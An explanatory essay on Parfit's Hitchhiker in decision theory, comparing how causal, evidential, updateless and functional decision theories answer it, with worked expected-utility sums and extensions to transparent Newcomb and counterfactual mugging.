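# The case for updatelessness from Parfit's Hitchhiker, and objections to it

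## The hitchhiker's problem and why two standard theories refuse to pay

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. A person stranded in a desert can get a ride to safety only by promising to pay for it afterwards, and the driver can tell whether she means it. Once she is safe, paying gains her nothing. An agent who follows either of the two leading theories of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT), would not pay once she was safe, so the driver will probably leave her in the desert. Newer theories, including Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), imply that she should pay.

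### The case and where it comes from

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version of the problem with numbers. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride into the city if she agrees to visit a cash machine there and hand over $1,000. The driver cannot enforce the deal after they arrive, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying in the desert would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. The dollar figures represent utility, a measure of how much the agent cares about an outcome, so they already include everything that matters to her. The question is whether she should pay once she is in the city.

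In the milder original, Parfit (1984) imagines in *Reasons and Persons* that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He flags down the only other driver and promises a great reward for a lift home, where he keeps his money. Parfit stipulates that he is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would not do it. The driver can tell, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

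Yudkowsky later changed the threat from a bad night to death by thirst. The wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes his version, in which the price is $100, both people are perfectly selfish game theorists, and the driver is Paul Ekman, who is very good at reading faces. The entry also points out that the bargain's timing is odd, because people often give something up now to gain something later, while the hitchhiker has to pay after she has already been rescued.

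The driver's 99% accuracy matters because it makes it possible to reach the city and refuse to pay. In Parfit's telling, a never self-denying traveller always gives himself away, so he never reaches home and never faces the choice about paying. If the driver is wrong 1% of the time, an occasional liar gets through, and we can ask without contradiction what she ought to do once she is in the city.

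Many people feel that she should obviously pay, and some of their reasons have nothing to do with the puzzle. She might feel guilty. She might meet the driver again, or get a name for cheating people who save her life. Any of these would change the numbers: if guilt would cost her the equivalent of $1,500, then refusing is worth −1,500 and paying −1,000, and nobody disputes that she should pay. The case therefore excludes them by stipulation. No one will ever hear what she did, she will not see the driver again, she will feel no guilt, and the driver's welfare is nothing to her. (Parfit is careful on this last point. A self-interested person need not be selfish, since the good of people she loves can be part of her own good. What the case needs is that paying is worse for her once everything she cares about has gone into the scales.)

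### Expected utility, priors and policies

CDT and EDT both start from an act's expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines as the average of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the agent in the desert says she will pay but intends to keep her money. With probability 0.99, the driver catches the lie and the agent dies, which has a utility of −1,000,000. With probability 0.01, she gets a free ride, which has a utility of 0. The expected utility of lying is 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000, slightly better than certain death.

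The probabilities in that sum come from her prior, which describes the problem before she observes that she is in the city. When she observes this, she updates by dropping every possibility in which the driver left her behind and scaling up the rest until they sum to one. A rescue she had given a 1% chance is now certain, and the 99% in which she died no longer enters her calculations.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation an agent might make, for instance "if I find myself in the city, pay". Standard CDT and EDT wait for the observation and then assess the single action. One could instead assess the whole policy under the prior, which still assigns probability to the agent dying in the desert.

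### The two rules

They part ways over what it means for an outcome to be probable if the agent does something. Yudkowsky and Soares write the evidential rule like this:

EDT(P, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what she has observed, and a for any action in A, the set of actions open to her. V is the utility of the outcome, E is its expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". "Argmax" picks out the action that makes the expression after it as large as possible. So for each action, she works out the utility she should expect if she has observed x and performs a, then chooses the action for which this is highest. She has to give each action some chance of happening, because she cannot condition on something she has ruled out.

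The causal rule has two extra ingredients:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

G is a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. The operator "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the action to a as if someone had fixed it from outside. The agent then recalculates the probabilities of whatever lies downstream of the action and leaves the rest unchanged.

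Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, distinguishes two kinds of comparison, using smoking as an example. EDT relies on the first kind, such as comparing the average utility of people who in fact smoke with that of people who in fact don't. CDT relies on the second, such as comparing how people would fare on average if all of them smoked with how they would fare if none did.

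EDT and CDT can recommend different acts, as a toy example in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows. Someone is convinced that smoking is harmless but that a gene causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. Smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer −10. She thinks cancer is 80% likely given that she smokes and 20% likely given that she doesn't. On EDT, the expected value of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so she should abstain. On CDT she should smoke, since smoking doesn't affect whether she has the gene and adds 1 whether or not she has it. Schwarz sums up the dispute as one between choosing acts that would be good news and choosing acts that bring about good outcomes. The dispute has lasted more than fifty years, and Sjölander still reports no consensus.

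### The choice in the city

In the city, both rules recommend refusing to pay. The agent has observed her arrival, so in EDT's calculation x includes her rescue. Given her arrival, paying leaves her alive but $1,000 poorer, a value of −1,000, while refusing leaves her alive with her money, a value of 0. She refuses because learning that she was about to lose $1,000 would be bad news, with no good news to offset it.

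CDT evaluates paying by its causal effects. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) models the case with a graph in which the driver's prediction may influence whether the agent pays, since the agent sees the prediction. The graph has no arrow from paying back to the prediction. When a CDT agent compares paying with not paying, she therefore holds the prediction fixed, and only her bank balance changes. The totals are again −1,000 and 0, so she refuses too.

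EDT's verdict may be more surprising than CDT's, because EDT has a reputation for doing well against predictors. That reputation comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take a closed box, or take it together with a transparent box containing £1,000. A reliable predictor has already put £1,000,000 in the closed box if she foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and nothing if she foresaw that the agent would take both. For an agent who is 95% confident in the prediction, Schwarz calculates the expected payoffs under EDT as £950,000 for taking the closed box alone and £51,000 for taking both. The agent should therefore take only the closed box according to EDT, but both according to CDT, since the choice can't affect what is already in the closed box.

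The driver closely resembles that predictor, but EDT still doesn't favour paying. Taking only the closed box is evidence about contents the agent hasn't yet seen, whereas the hitchhiker in the city already knows that the driver rescued her. The probability of the rescue is 1 whether she pays or refuses, so neither choice can be further evidence for it.

If half of a thousand travellers would pay and half would not, and the driver misreads one person in a hundred of either kind, then 495 payers and 5 refusers reach the city. Across all thousand travellers, being the sort of person who pays is strongly correlated with survival. But an EDT agent who has updated on her arrival considers only the 500 who reached the city. Among them there is no such correlation, because all of them survived, and the five refusers each have $1,000 more than each payer.

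The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if someone opens the box. Schwarz sets an exercise in which the predictor threatens to reveal the contents before the choice unless the agent pays £100,000, and EDT implies that she should pay. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever they are, so she can expect about £51,000. If she pays to stay ignorant, she can expect £850,000. What the hitchhiker sees when she reaches the city affects her choice in the same way as seeing into the box, but she isn't offered a way to avoid the information.

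### Back in the desert

Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably assume that CDT and EDT agents are clever enough to know what they would do on arrival, so in the desert the agent already knows that she will refuse to pay. If she says "I will pay", she is lying, and 99 times in 100 the driver detects the lie and leaves her to die. The argument depends on her self-knowledge, at least where the driver detects lies rather than predicting actions directly. An agent who sincerely believed that she would pay, and changed her mind at the cash machine, would get a free ride.

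Parfit rejects the objection that a self-interested hitchhiker should simply decide, in the desert, to keep her promise because that decision would save her life. She knows that paying will be worse for her once she is home, and that she never does what is worse for her. She therefore knows that she will not pay, and she cannot decide to do what she knows she will not do. If she *can* decide to keep her promise, she must believe that she sometimes does what is worse for her, in which case she is no longer the person in Parfit's example.

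The hitchhiker could get out of the desert if she could bind herself, that is, fix her later behaviour in advance so that she has no decision left to make in the city. A CDT agent with a device that would take $1,000 from her account on arrival would switch it on at once, because doing so would cause the driver to believe her. An EDT agent would do the same, and both would be much better off. But the hitchhiker has no such device. She can offer only a forecast of what she will freely choose in the city, where, under her own theory, the rational choice will be to refuse to pay.

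The theory's defenders argue that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to act irrationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out this argument for Newcomb's problem, where the irrational act is leaving the £1,000 behind. Parfit calls cases of this general kind "rational irrationality". On that view, the hitchhiker who would refuse to pay in the city makes no error. She is unlucky to need a ride from someone who only picks up people disposed to act against their own interests. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory whose followers die because they cannot make a credible promise is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice. Both sides agree that paying in the city yields −1,000 and refusing yields 0, and that she would have done better as someone who pays. They disagree about whether she makes a mistake by keeping her $1,000 once she reaches the city.

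## How updateless and functional decision theory choose to pay

UDT and FDT both imply that the hitchhiker should pay, and for the same reason. When she sees that she is in the city, she still assigns the original probability to the possibility that the driver left her in the desert. She decides whether to pay partly based on what her decision implies about whether the driver leaves her there.

### Dai's algorithm

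Wei Dai set out UDT in a 2009 blog post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He describes an AI that can read its own source code, S. The AI receives an input X, containing all its memories and everything it senses, and must return an output Y, its decision. Dai asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some other output Z.

If S returns Y on input X, any larger program that calls S on X gets Y back and continues from there. This output also affects programs that call a different subroutine, as long as that subroutine always returns the same outputs as S. Dai treats the physical universe as a larger program that contains the agent's decision-making, perhaps in several places. Since the agent doesn't know exactly which universe she is in, she has a list of candidate world-programs and a utility function over the ways they might run.

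On receiving X, S looks through the world-programs for the places where something depends on its answer to X. For each possible output, it then assigns probabilities to the ways the world-programs might run if it returned that output. It returns the output with the highest expected utility, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

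The sum runs over every E, where each E is a complete history of how all the world-programs run. U(E) is the utility of that history, and M(X, Y, E) is its probability if the algorithm outputs Y on input X. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and doesn't specify how it works, because he had no theory of how a program should handle uncertainty about the consequences of its own output.

S never updates on X and uses it only to identify which answer it is now choosing. If nothing in a world-program depends on that answer, the program adds the same amount to the total for every possible answer, so S can ignore it. But S still counts any program in which something depends on the answer, even if S never actually receives X in that program.

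The desert is a world of that sort. Dai wrote a short program to model a related puzzle, counterfactual mugging, and a similar one is easy to sketch for the hitchhiker. In it, the driver predicts what S would return on the input "in the city". She probably gives the agent a ride if S would return "pay", and probably doesn't if S would return "refuse". The program calls S on "in the city" only if the agent gets there, and deducts $1,000 if the answer is "pay". What S returns on that input therefore affects both whether the agent gets a ride and whether it pays.

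Dai's 2010 revision of the algorithm is known as UDT1.1. Before considering its input X, it scores every policy, meaning a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and finds the best one. It then looks up what that policy prescribes for X. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example where this matters. An agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but she gets nothing if she would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Under the 2009 version, if she expects that she would have chosen $10 had the coin landed the other way, then $10 is her best choice now too. Under UDT1.1, she compares whole policies and chooses $20 however the coin lands.

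Assuming the hitchhiker asks for the ride in any case, only her response on arrival matters, so she has no other responses to coordinate it with. Choosing the best response therefore gives the same result as choosing the best policy, and she pays under both versions.

### The calculation from the prior

The original problem specifies only how well the driver detects lies. Suppose she recognises sincere promises equally well, so that she is right about 99% of payers and 99% of refusers. Under the prior, the two policies have these expected utilities:

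Paying: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

Refusing: −990,000, as already calculated for an insincere promise

An updateless agent standing at the cash machine still compares these two numbers, where a CDT or EDT agent compares −1,000 with 0.

The driver can be much less accurate than this. If she is right with probability p about either kind of agent, paying is worth −1,000p − 1,000,000(1 − p) and refusing is worth −1,000,000p. The two are equal when p = 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, so paying is better whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. If she is right 99% of the time, the agent should pay up to about $989,900 for the ride.

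The driver may be better at judging one kind of agent than the other, so let t be a payer's chance of rescue and f a refuser's. Paying is better when (t − f) × 1,000,000 is greater than t × 1,000. Since t can't exceed 1, paying is always better if being a payer raises the chance of rescue by more than a tenth of a percentage point. This matters for the objections to FDT that concern how much of the driver's accuracy the agent may count as depending on her choice.

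### FDT's rule

Yudkowsky and Soares write their rule in the same form as the causal one:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The graph G now has arrows for logical and mathematical dependence as well as for cause and effect. Inside the "do", FDT(P, G, x) stands for a node in the agent's model of the world that represents what her decision function returns, given her beliefs and her observation x. An FDT agent imagines this function returning a different answer and recalculates everything that depends on it, whereas a CDT agent imagines her physical act changing.

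Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation she traces *subjunctive dependence*. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, even though neither affects the other, because both outputs depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, and painting one green wouldn't change the other. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, as when a scribe copies down a calculator's answer and would have written something else if the answer had been different.

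The causal rule conditions on the observation x, while FDT's rule uses x only to name the node. When the agent sees the city, she now chooses what her function returns on the input "in the city", and her model still includes the desert. If she imagines that the function returns "refuse", she has to imagine that the driver probably left her behind, even though she can see the cash machine.

As written, the rule picks a single action for the current observation, like Dai's 2009 version. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that picks policies, which makes a difference in some problems with several agents but in none of the problems in their paper. Another difference from UDT may be deeper. Soares, as quoted on LessWrong, says Dai doesn't endorse using causal-style graphs here and hopes instead for something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities, extended to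 cover uncertainty about logic.

### The standpoint does the work

CDT and EDT would also recommend paying if the agent used them to choose a policy before the driver read her face, just as they would recommend that she bind herself to pay. Under both theories, the expected value would then be −10,990 for paying and −990,000 for refusing, without relying on subjunctive dependence.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, reach the same conclusion about transparent Newcomb, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider equivalent to the hitchhiker's problem. Updateless versions of CDT and EDT recommend the same choice as FDT there, and the paper attributes FDT's recommendation to its updatelessness, not to its notion of dependence. That notion does make a difference in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Each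 player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An updateless CDT agent still betrays her copy, while an FDT agent cooperates.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that assessing policies isn't enough on its own. If the hitchhiker compares "pay on arrival" with "refuse on arrival" but takes her arrival for granted, the payoffs are again −1,000 and 0. She also has to stop conditioning on what she sees.

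Under CDT, the choice of policy also depends on exactly when it is made. Suppose the driver has read the agent's face but hasn't yet announced her decision. A CDT agent choosing a policy at that point would choose not to pay, because nothing the agent does can now change the reading. An EDT agent would still choose to pay, since being a payer is evidence that the driver will say yes.

### Updateless agents still learn

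An updateless agent still uses evidence, as Dai's urn example shows. An urn contains five red and five white balls. As someone draws them out one by one, the agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that appears. Suppose the first ball is red. She chooses her answer to the input "one red so far" by its effect across every possible order of the ten balls. Her answer affects her score only in the half of those orders that start with red. In those orders, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so the answer with the best average score is 4/9, which is also what an agent who updated would say.

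*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives an apparent counterexample to FDT. Someone whose prior was that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that avocado has the higher expected utility under her prior, and that FDT as he understands it would have her choose it, which is plainly wrong.

Abram Demski, who defends such theories, replied in the comments that MacAskill had evaluated the wrong thing. The agent chooses a response to what she has learned, and "hummus if I turn out to like hummus" does better under the prior than "avocado whatever happens". Suppose she was initially 70% confident that she would prefer avocado, and her favourite sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0. Under the prior, always taking avocado is worth 0.7, while taking whichever she turns out to like is worth 1.

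Demski's reply seems right to me about what the theory implies, and it also shows more precisely where the theory disagrees with CDT and EDT.

Updating and updateless agents choose differently only when a response to an observation matters in worlds without that observation. An agent who finds that she likes hummus can safely ignore the worlds where she likes avocado, because her response makes no difference there. But the hitchhiker's choice in the city matters a great deal in the worlds where she never gets there.

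### Supposing the impossible

The reasoning so far assumes that if the agent were to refuse in the city, the driver would probably have foreseen it. FDT treats this as a claim about a mathematical function. If the function returns "pay" on a given input, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. To evaluate refusing, the agent therefore has to reason from a counterpossible, a supposition that is mathematically impossible.

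Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, objects that we have no good models of such suppositions. In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If the function in fact returns "pay", then from the supposition that it returns "refuse" we can derive both that the driver leaves the agent to die and that the driver takes her home for free. Her probabilities would also become incoherent, since she would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear whether supposing that FDT gives a different answer here means supposing that it gives different answers to other problems. If it does, she might choose an act for the advantages of choosing differently somewhere else.

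Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this difficulty is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they call it technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. It is harder to suppose that something one has already proved is false, but an agent who is still deliberating may not yet know what her function returns.

Schwarz asks why they don't use an ordinary supposition instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". That would be enough for the hitchhiker, because agents who refuse to pay are possible and the driver usually recognizes them. This repair would not persuade Schwarz, because he also thinks that how an agent came to face a choice is generally irrelevant to what she should now do.

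### A driver who only reads faces

MacAskill argues that a predictor needn't run the agent's algorithm, or anything like it. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, and the predictor only asks where people come from. On the most natural reading of FDT, this is a mere statistical correlation, so an FDT agent would take both boxes, as a CDT agent would. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. Reading faces seems to be one of them, since the driver doesn't simulate the hitchhiker's reasoning at the cash machine. So by this argument, an FDT agent should refuse to pay in a case meant to show FDT's advantage.

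The best reply is that the hitchhiker herself does the relevant computation. To promise honestly, she has to forecast what she will do in the city. If she forecasts this by working through the decision she will face there, her forecast and her later choice depend on the same function. The driver can then learn the result by reading in her face whether she believes her promise, without computing the function, just as the scribe can copy a calculator's answer without doing any arithmetic.

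This reply doesn't cover every driver. If the hitchhiker's only reason for believing she will pay is that she has always paid her debts, her face reveals her opinion of her own record, and its link to her present reasoning is much weaker. If the driver judges people by their accents, there may be no link at all. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post, suggests that a human hitchhiker might do best to become genuinely willing to pay, by dwelling on her gratitude to the driver. But a CDT agent would do that too if she could, because doing it in the desert causes the rescue.

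Demski doesn't think an FDT agent should always take one box when the predictor is crude. He also suggests that dependence can be partial. Suppose 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that influences how they choose. If a Scot imagines her reasoning reaching a different conclusion, she might also imagine those 10% choosing differently and the predictor's view of Scots shifting slightly. In Newcomb's problem, such a small shift may not change the prediction. But the hitchhiker has enough reason to pay if doing so raises her chance of rescue by a tenth of a percentage point.

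### Jumps, and calculators with minus signs

MacAskill's next objection is that no sharp line separates predictors from mere regularities. If a physical process, such as a gene, influences both how people choose and whether the box is full, FDT implies taking both boxes. But if someone inspects the gene and fills the box accordingly, and we make that person gradually more sophisticated, at some point FDT must switch to taking one box. It seems implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) poses a similar challenge to anyone who rejects CDT's answer in Newcomb's problem. It orders cases from a smoking lesion to Newcomb's predictor, including one in which the prediction is the same for all participants, and asks where in that series they start to disagree with CDT.

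Demski answers that verdicts can flip in every theory based on expected utility. If one option is worth 1 and another 0.999, a tiny change can reverse their order, and CDT's advice can flip when the probability of one causal structure rises slightly. This answer is good only if dependence comes in degrees, because the verdict then flips only where the two options are almost equally good. If dependence is all or nothing, a small change in the predictor could move the hitchhiker's expected utility by hundreds of thousands. FDT has no agreed measure of dependence to settle which is true.

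MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the negative of each sum if the sign means what it means here, but the same sums as ours if the foreigners use the sign the opposite way. The machinery is the same either way, so he argues that there is no fact about whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm.

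*Pragmatic FDT* drops the question of identity and counts it as enough that a known relabelling turns one calculator's outputs into the other's, and that the agent can test and use this. This suits the hitchhiker's driver, who only needs to have learned which expressions go with which intentions. It helps less with the link between the hitchhiker's forecast and his choice, because people often predict their own behaviour using shortcuts they don't use when deciding.

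Demski says work on logical uncertainty has produced something like probabilities for agents who don't know all the consequences of their beliefs, which partly answers the worry about incoherence. But he concedes that it has not produced the counterfactuals FDT needs. He calls specifying them "a grave difficulty" that would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it. He doubts that any can, because he thinks a causal decision theorist in a world governed by mathematics would eventually face the same problem. For now, he prefers to defend UDT on problems we can draw as a single-player game tree, where the best policy under the prior is well defined without counterpossibles.

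## From the hitchhiker to transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging

The reasoning that leads an updateless hitchhiker to pay applies whenever someone has acted on a prediction of how the agent would respond to an observation, even if the agent promised nothing. The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging both fit this description, but many people find giving up the money in these cases much stranger than paying the driver.

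### Newcomb's problem with both boxes in view

In the version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the transparent box A holds $1,000, the opaque box B holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. In the transparent version, which they credit to Drescher (2006), the agent can also see into B before choosing. The predictor filled B only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

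Suppose the agent sees both boxes full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and she has nothing left to be uncertain about. An FDT agent still allows for the possibility that B is empty. If she does find B empty, she will take both boxes, since leaving the $1,000 would gain her nothing. Her two options on seeing B full then have these expected utilities:

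Taking only B: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

Taking both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

(The paper misprints the first term of the second sum, which should be $10,010.) So she takes only B and leaves $1,000 that she can see. With an opaque box, one-boxing would be worth $990,000. Seeing inside adds $10, because when the predictor wrongly leaves B empty, she notices and takes the $1,000.

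Yudkowsky and Soares claim that one-boxing here is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver, and the payoffs support this. Subtracting $1,001,000 from every payoff doesn't change how the options rank, and it gives the hitchhiker's payoffs. A full box with the $1,000 left behind becomes −1,000, her payoff for paying. A full box with everything taken becomes 0, her payoff for refusing, and an empty box becomes −1,000,000, her payoff for dying in the desert. The two sums above become −10,990 and −990,000, as they were for her.

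Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to what is most vivid in each story, which is death in the desert for the hitchhiker and the abandoned money for the transparent boxes. The hitchhiker also has a moral reason to pay, since refusing would betray someone who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

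That seems fair, but it doesn't tell us which intuition to give up. Someone who is sure about taking both boxes can conclude that the hitchhiker should keep her money, and that this looks wrong because of the moral overtones. The intuitions also vary more than the contrast suggests. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were following EDT. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasons also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent.

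### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described a harder case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin and, because the coin came up tails, asks her for $100. Omega would have given her $10,000 on heads, but only if it predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. She learns this only after the toss, so she had no chance to commit to paying beforehand, and she will never meet Omega again.

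CDT and EDT both imply that she should refuse, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* explains. According to the entry, the answer is undefined in timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, while UDT clearly implies paying. Nesov makes the offer unique because, if Omega kept coming back, paying today could improve her chances next time, and even a CDT agent might pay.

Dai used this case as his first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His program starts the agent with $100 and runs once for each side of the coin. (He has Omega ask on heads; Nesov's labels are kept here.) On tails, the program calls the agent's algorithm and deducts $100 if the answer is to pay. On heads, it calls a prediction of that same answer and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that she would pay. With a perfect predictor, the totals are:

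Paying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050

Refusing: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

The $4,950 difference is the expected gain Nesov calculates from before the toss. Paying is better even if Omega is imperfect, provided it predicts payers and refusers with equal accuracy and that accuracy is above 50.5%. The agent knows the coin landed tails, but Dai's algorithm never sets the probability of the run where it landed heads to zero, because what happens in that run depends on the answer she is giving now.

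### How far back the agent has to stand

The hitchhiker in the city already has her benefit, since she is alive. If the driver never makes mistakes, every payer the driver asks for money is someone the driver has saved. To see the point of paying, the hitchhiker only has to think back to the moment before the driver read her face. The agent who sees two full boxes is in the same position, because the $1,000,000 is in front of her and the predictor made its decision only a short time ago.

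The mugged agent gets nothing for paying, because Omega would give her the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads, and she knows it landed tails. Evaluating the choice from just before Omega predicted her answer doesn't help if she already knows about the tails, since Omega pays nobody on tails. To justify paying, she has to evaluate the choice as if she didn't yet know how the coin landed.

Nesov's postscript makes this even harder. Suppose the coin was deterministic, so that heads was never going to come up in any world the agent cares about. Then the $10,000 was never really available, though at an earlier time she didn't know that. An updateless agent keeps using the probabilities that reflected her ignorance.

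An agent can therefore consistently pay the driver and refuse to pay Omega. Whether the hitchhiker reaches the city depends on how she would act there, but how the coin lands doesn't depend on the agent. An agent could take as given everything she has observed except what depends on her own policy. At the cash machine, she would then still consider the possibility of being left in the desert, so she would pay. Facing Omega, she would take it as given that the coin landed tails, compare −100 with 0, and keep her money.

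In a symmetrical mugging, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 either way, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. Like the hitchhiker, the payer gains in the world she is actually in, whereas in Nesov's version a payer who sees tails loses $100.

The drawback of this intermediate position is that the agent won't follow her earlier plans. Before the toss, she would have paid up to $4,950 for a device that forced her to pay Omega on tails. She can accept this drawback if she pays the driver because her survival depends on her policy. But if she pays him because she would have bound herself in advance to do so, it is hard to see why she should refuse to pay Omega.

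### The argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer the second kind of reason. Applied to the hitchhiker, their argument from precommitment goes like this:

1. If the hitchhiker could bind herself in the desert to pay, it would be rational for her to do so.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to perform the act unbound, so long as others can predict that one will.
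3. So it is rational for her to pay, even though she has not bound herself.

Nobody disputes the first premise, so the argument depends on the step from binding oneself to act a certain way to acting that way freely. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this step on practical grounds. Binding takes foresight and can cost money, they argue, whereas an agent who acts as she would have bound herself to act gets the same results without either.

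To cover counterfactual mugging, the argument from the hitchhiker needs the stronger premise that it is rational to do whatever one *would* have bound oneself to do, had one known what was coming. The hitchhiker already wants to bind herself to paying while she is in the desert, and lacks only the means. The mugged agent never considered binding herself, because she first heard of the coin after it had landed.

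Work on "resoluteness" supports only something like the weaker step. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with present preferences. If a rational agent can be resolute, she argues, then paying for devices that close off options may be needlessly roundabout. A resolute hitchhiker could form a plan in the desert, promise sincerely, and carry the plan out at the cash machine. This doesn't extend to counterfactual mugging, because the agent there has made no plan to stick to.

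### The hitchhiker who would rather not know

A second argument starts from a widely accepted principle in economics that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Yudkowsky and Soares object to EDT because agents who follow it would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into the boxes.

An EDT hitchhiker would also want a blindfold. Suppose that after the driver has read her face, she must decide whether to authorise the payment without knowing whether she is in the city or still in the desert, and that the driver collects only in the city. Because she doesn't know whether she was saved, authorising the payment is evidence that the driver foresaw it and saved her, so its expected utility is −10,990, against −990,000 for refusing. She authorises it, and the driver, foreseeing this, probably takes her to the city. Without the blindfold, she would refuse once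 she saw the city, and the driver, foreseeing that, would probably leave her in the desert. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,010 for the blindfold.

This is an objection to EDT but not to CDT. A blindfolded CDT agent still refuses to pay, because authorising the payment can't change what the driver has already seen in her face, so the blindfold doesn't help her. An updateless agent pays whether or not she can see, so the blindfold doesn't help her either.

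An EDT agent can reasonably answer that information can't hurt someone when it affects only her own choice, but here the driver also acts on a forecast of what the hitchhiker will do once she is informed. Once she is in the city, seeing it saves her $1,000. She is harmed because the driver can foresee that she will look. So whether the information is bad for her again depends on whether we judge from the desert or from the city, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves hold that this argument and the one from precommitment get their force from the further claim that FDT agents end up with more utility.

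### Good dispositions and bad acts

Parfit rejects a principle very close to the step from binding to acting. The principle is that if it would be rational to give oneself a motive, and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on that motive can't be irrational. In his counterexample, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, and so was staying drugged while the robber was in the house, but what the man does in that state is still irrational.

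Parfit has another case without drugs, which avoids the objection that a drugged man isn't really choosing. Someone enslaves him on an island by threatening to blow it up. He frees himself by coming to believe, visibly and sincerely, that it is rational to ignore threats. Then his captor forgets about the change and threatens him again. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to ignore this threat and die, even though he is clear-headed and was right to acquire the belief he would be acting on.

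Schwarz objects to the same step for a different reason. He says that binding oneself turns one's future self into an automaton that executes a plan. He grants that ideally rational agents could do this, and would therefore take one box if they had known about the prediction in advance. But at that point they "wouldn't decide to do anything". If he is right, we can't infer which choice is rational from the fact that binding oneself is rational, because a bound agent never makes the choice. The natural reply is to cite Andreou's resolute agent, who sticks to her plan while still free to abandon it.

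In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes an alternative, "global" CDT, which applies CDT to everything. The right act, disposition, rule or sort of person to be is the one with the best expected effects. On this view, the hitchhiker should be someone who pays, because drivers rescue such people, but she does the wrong thing when she pays. MacAskill doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because the two verdicts apply to different things, rational to her disposition and irrational to her act.

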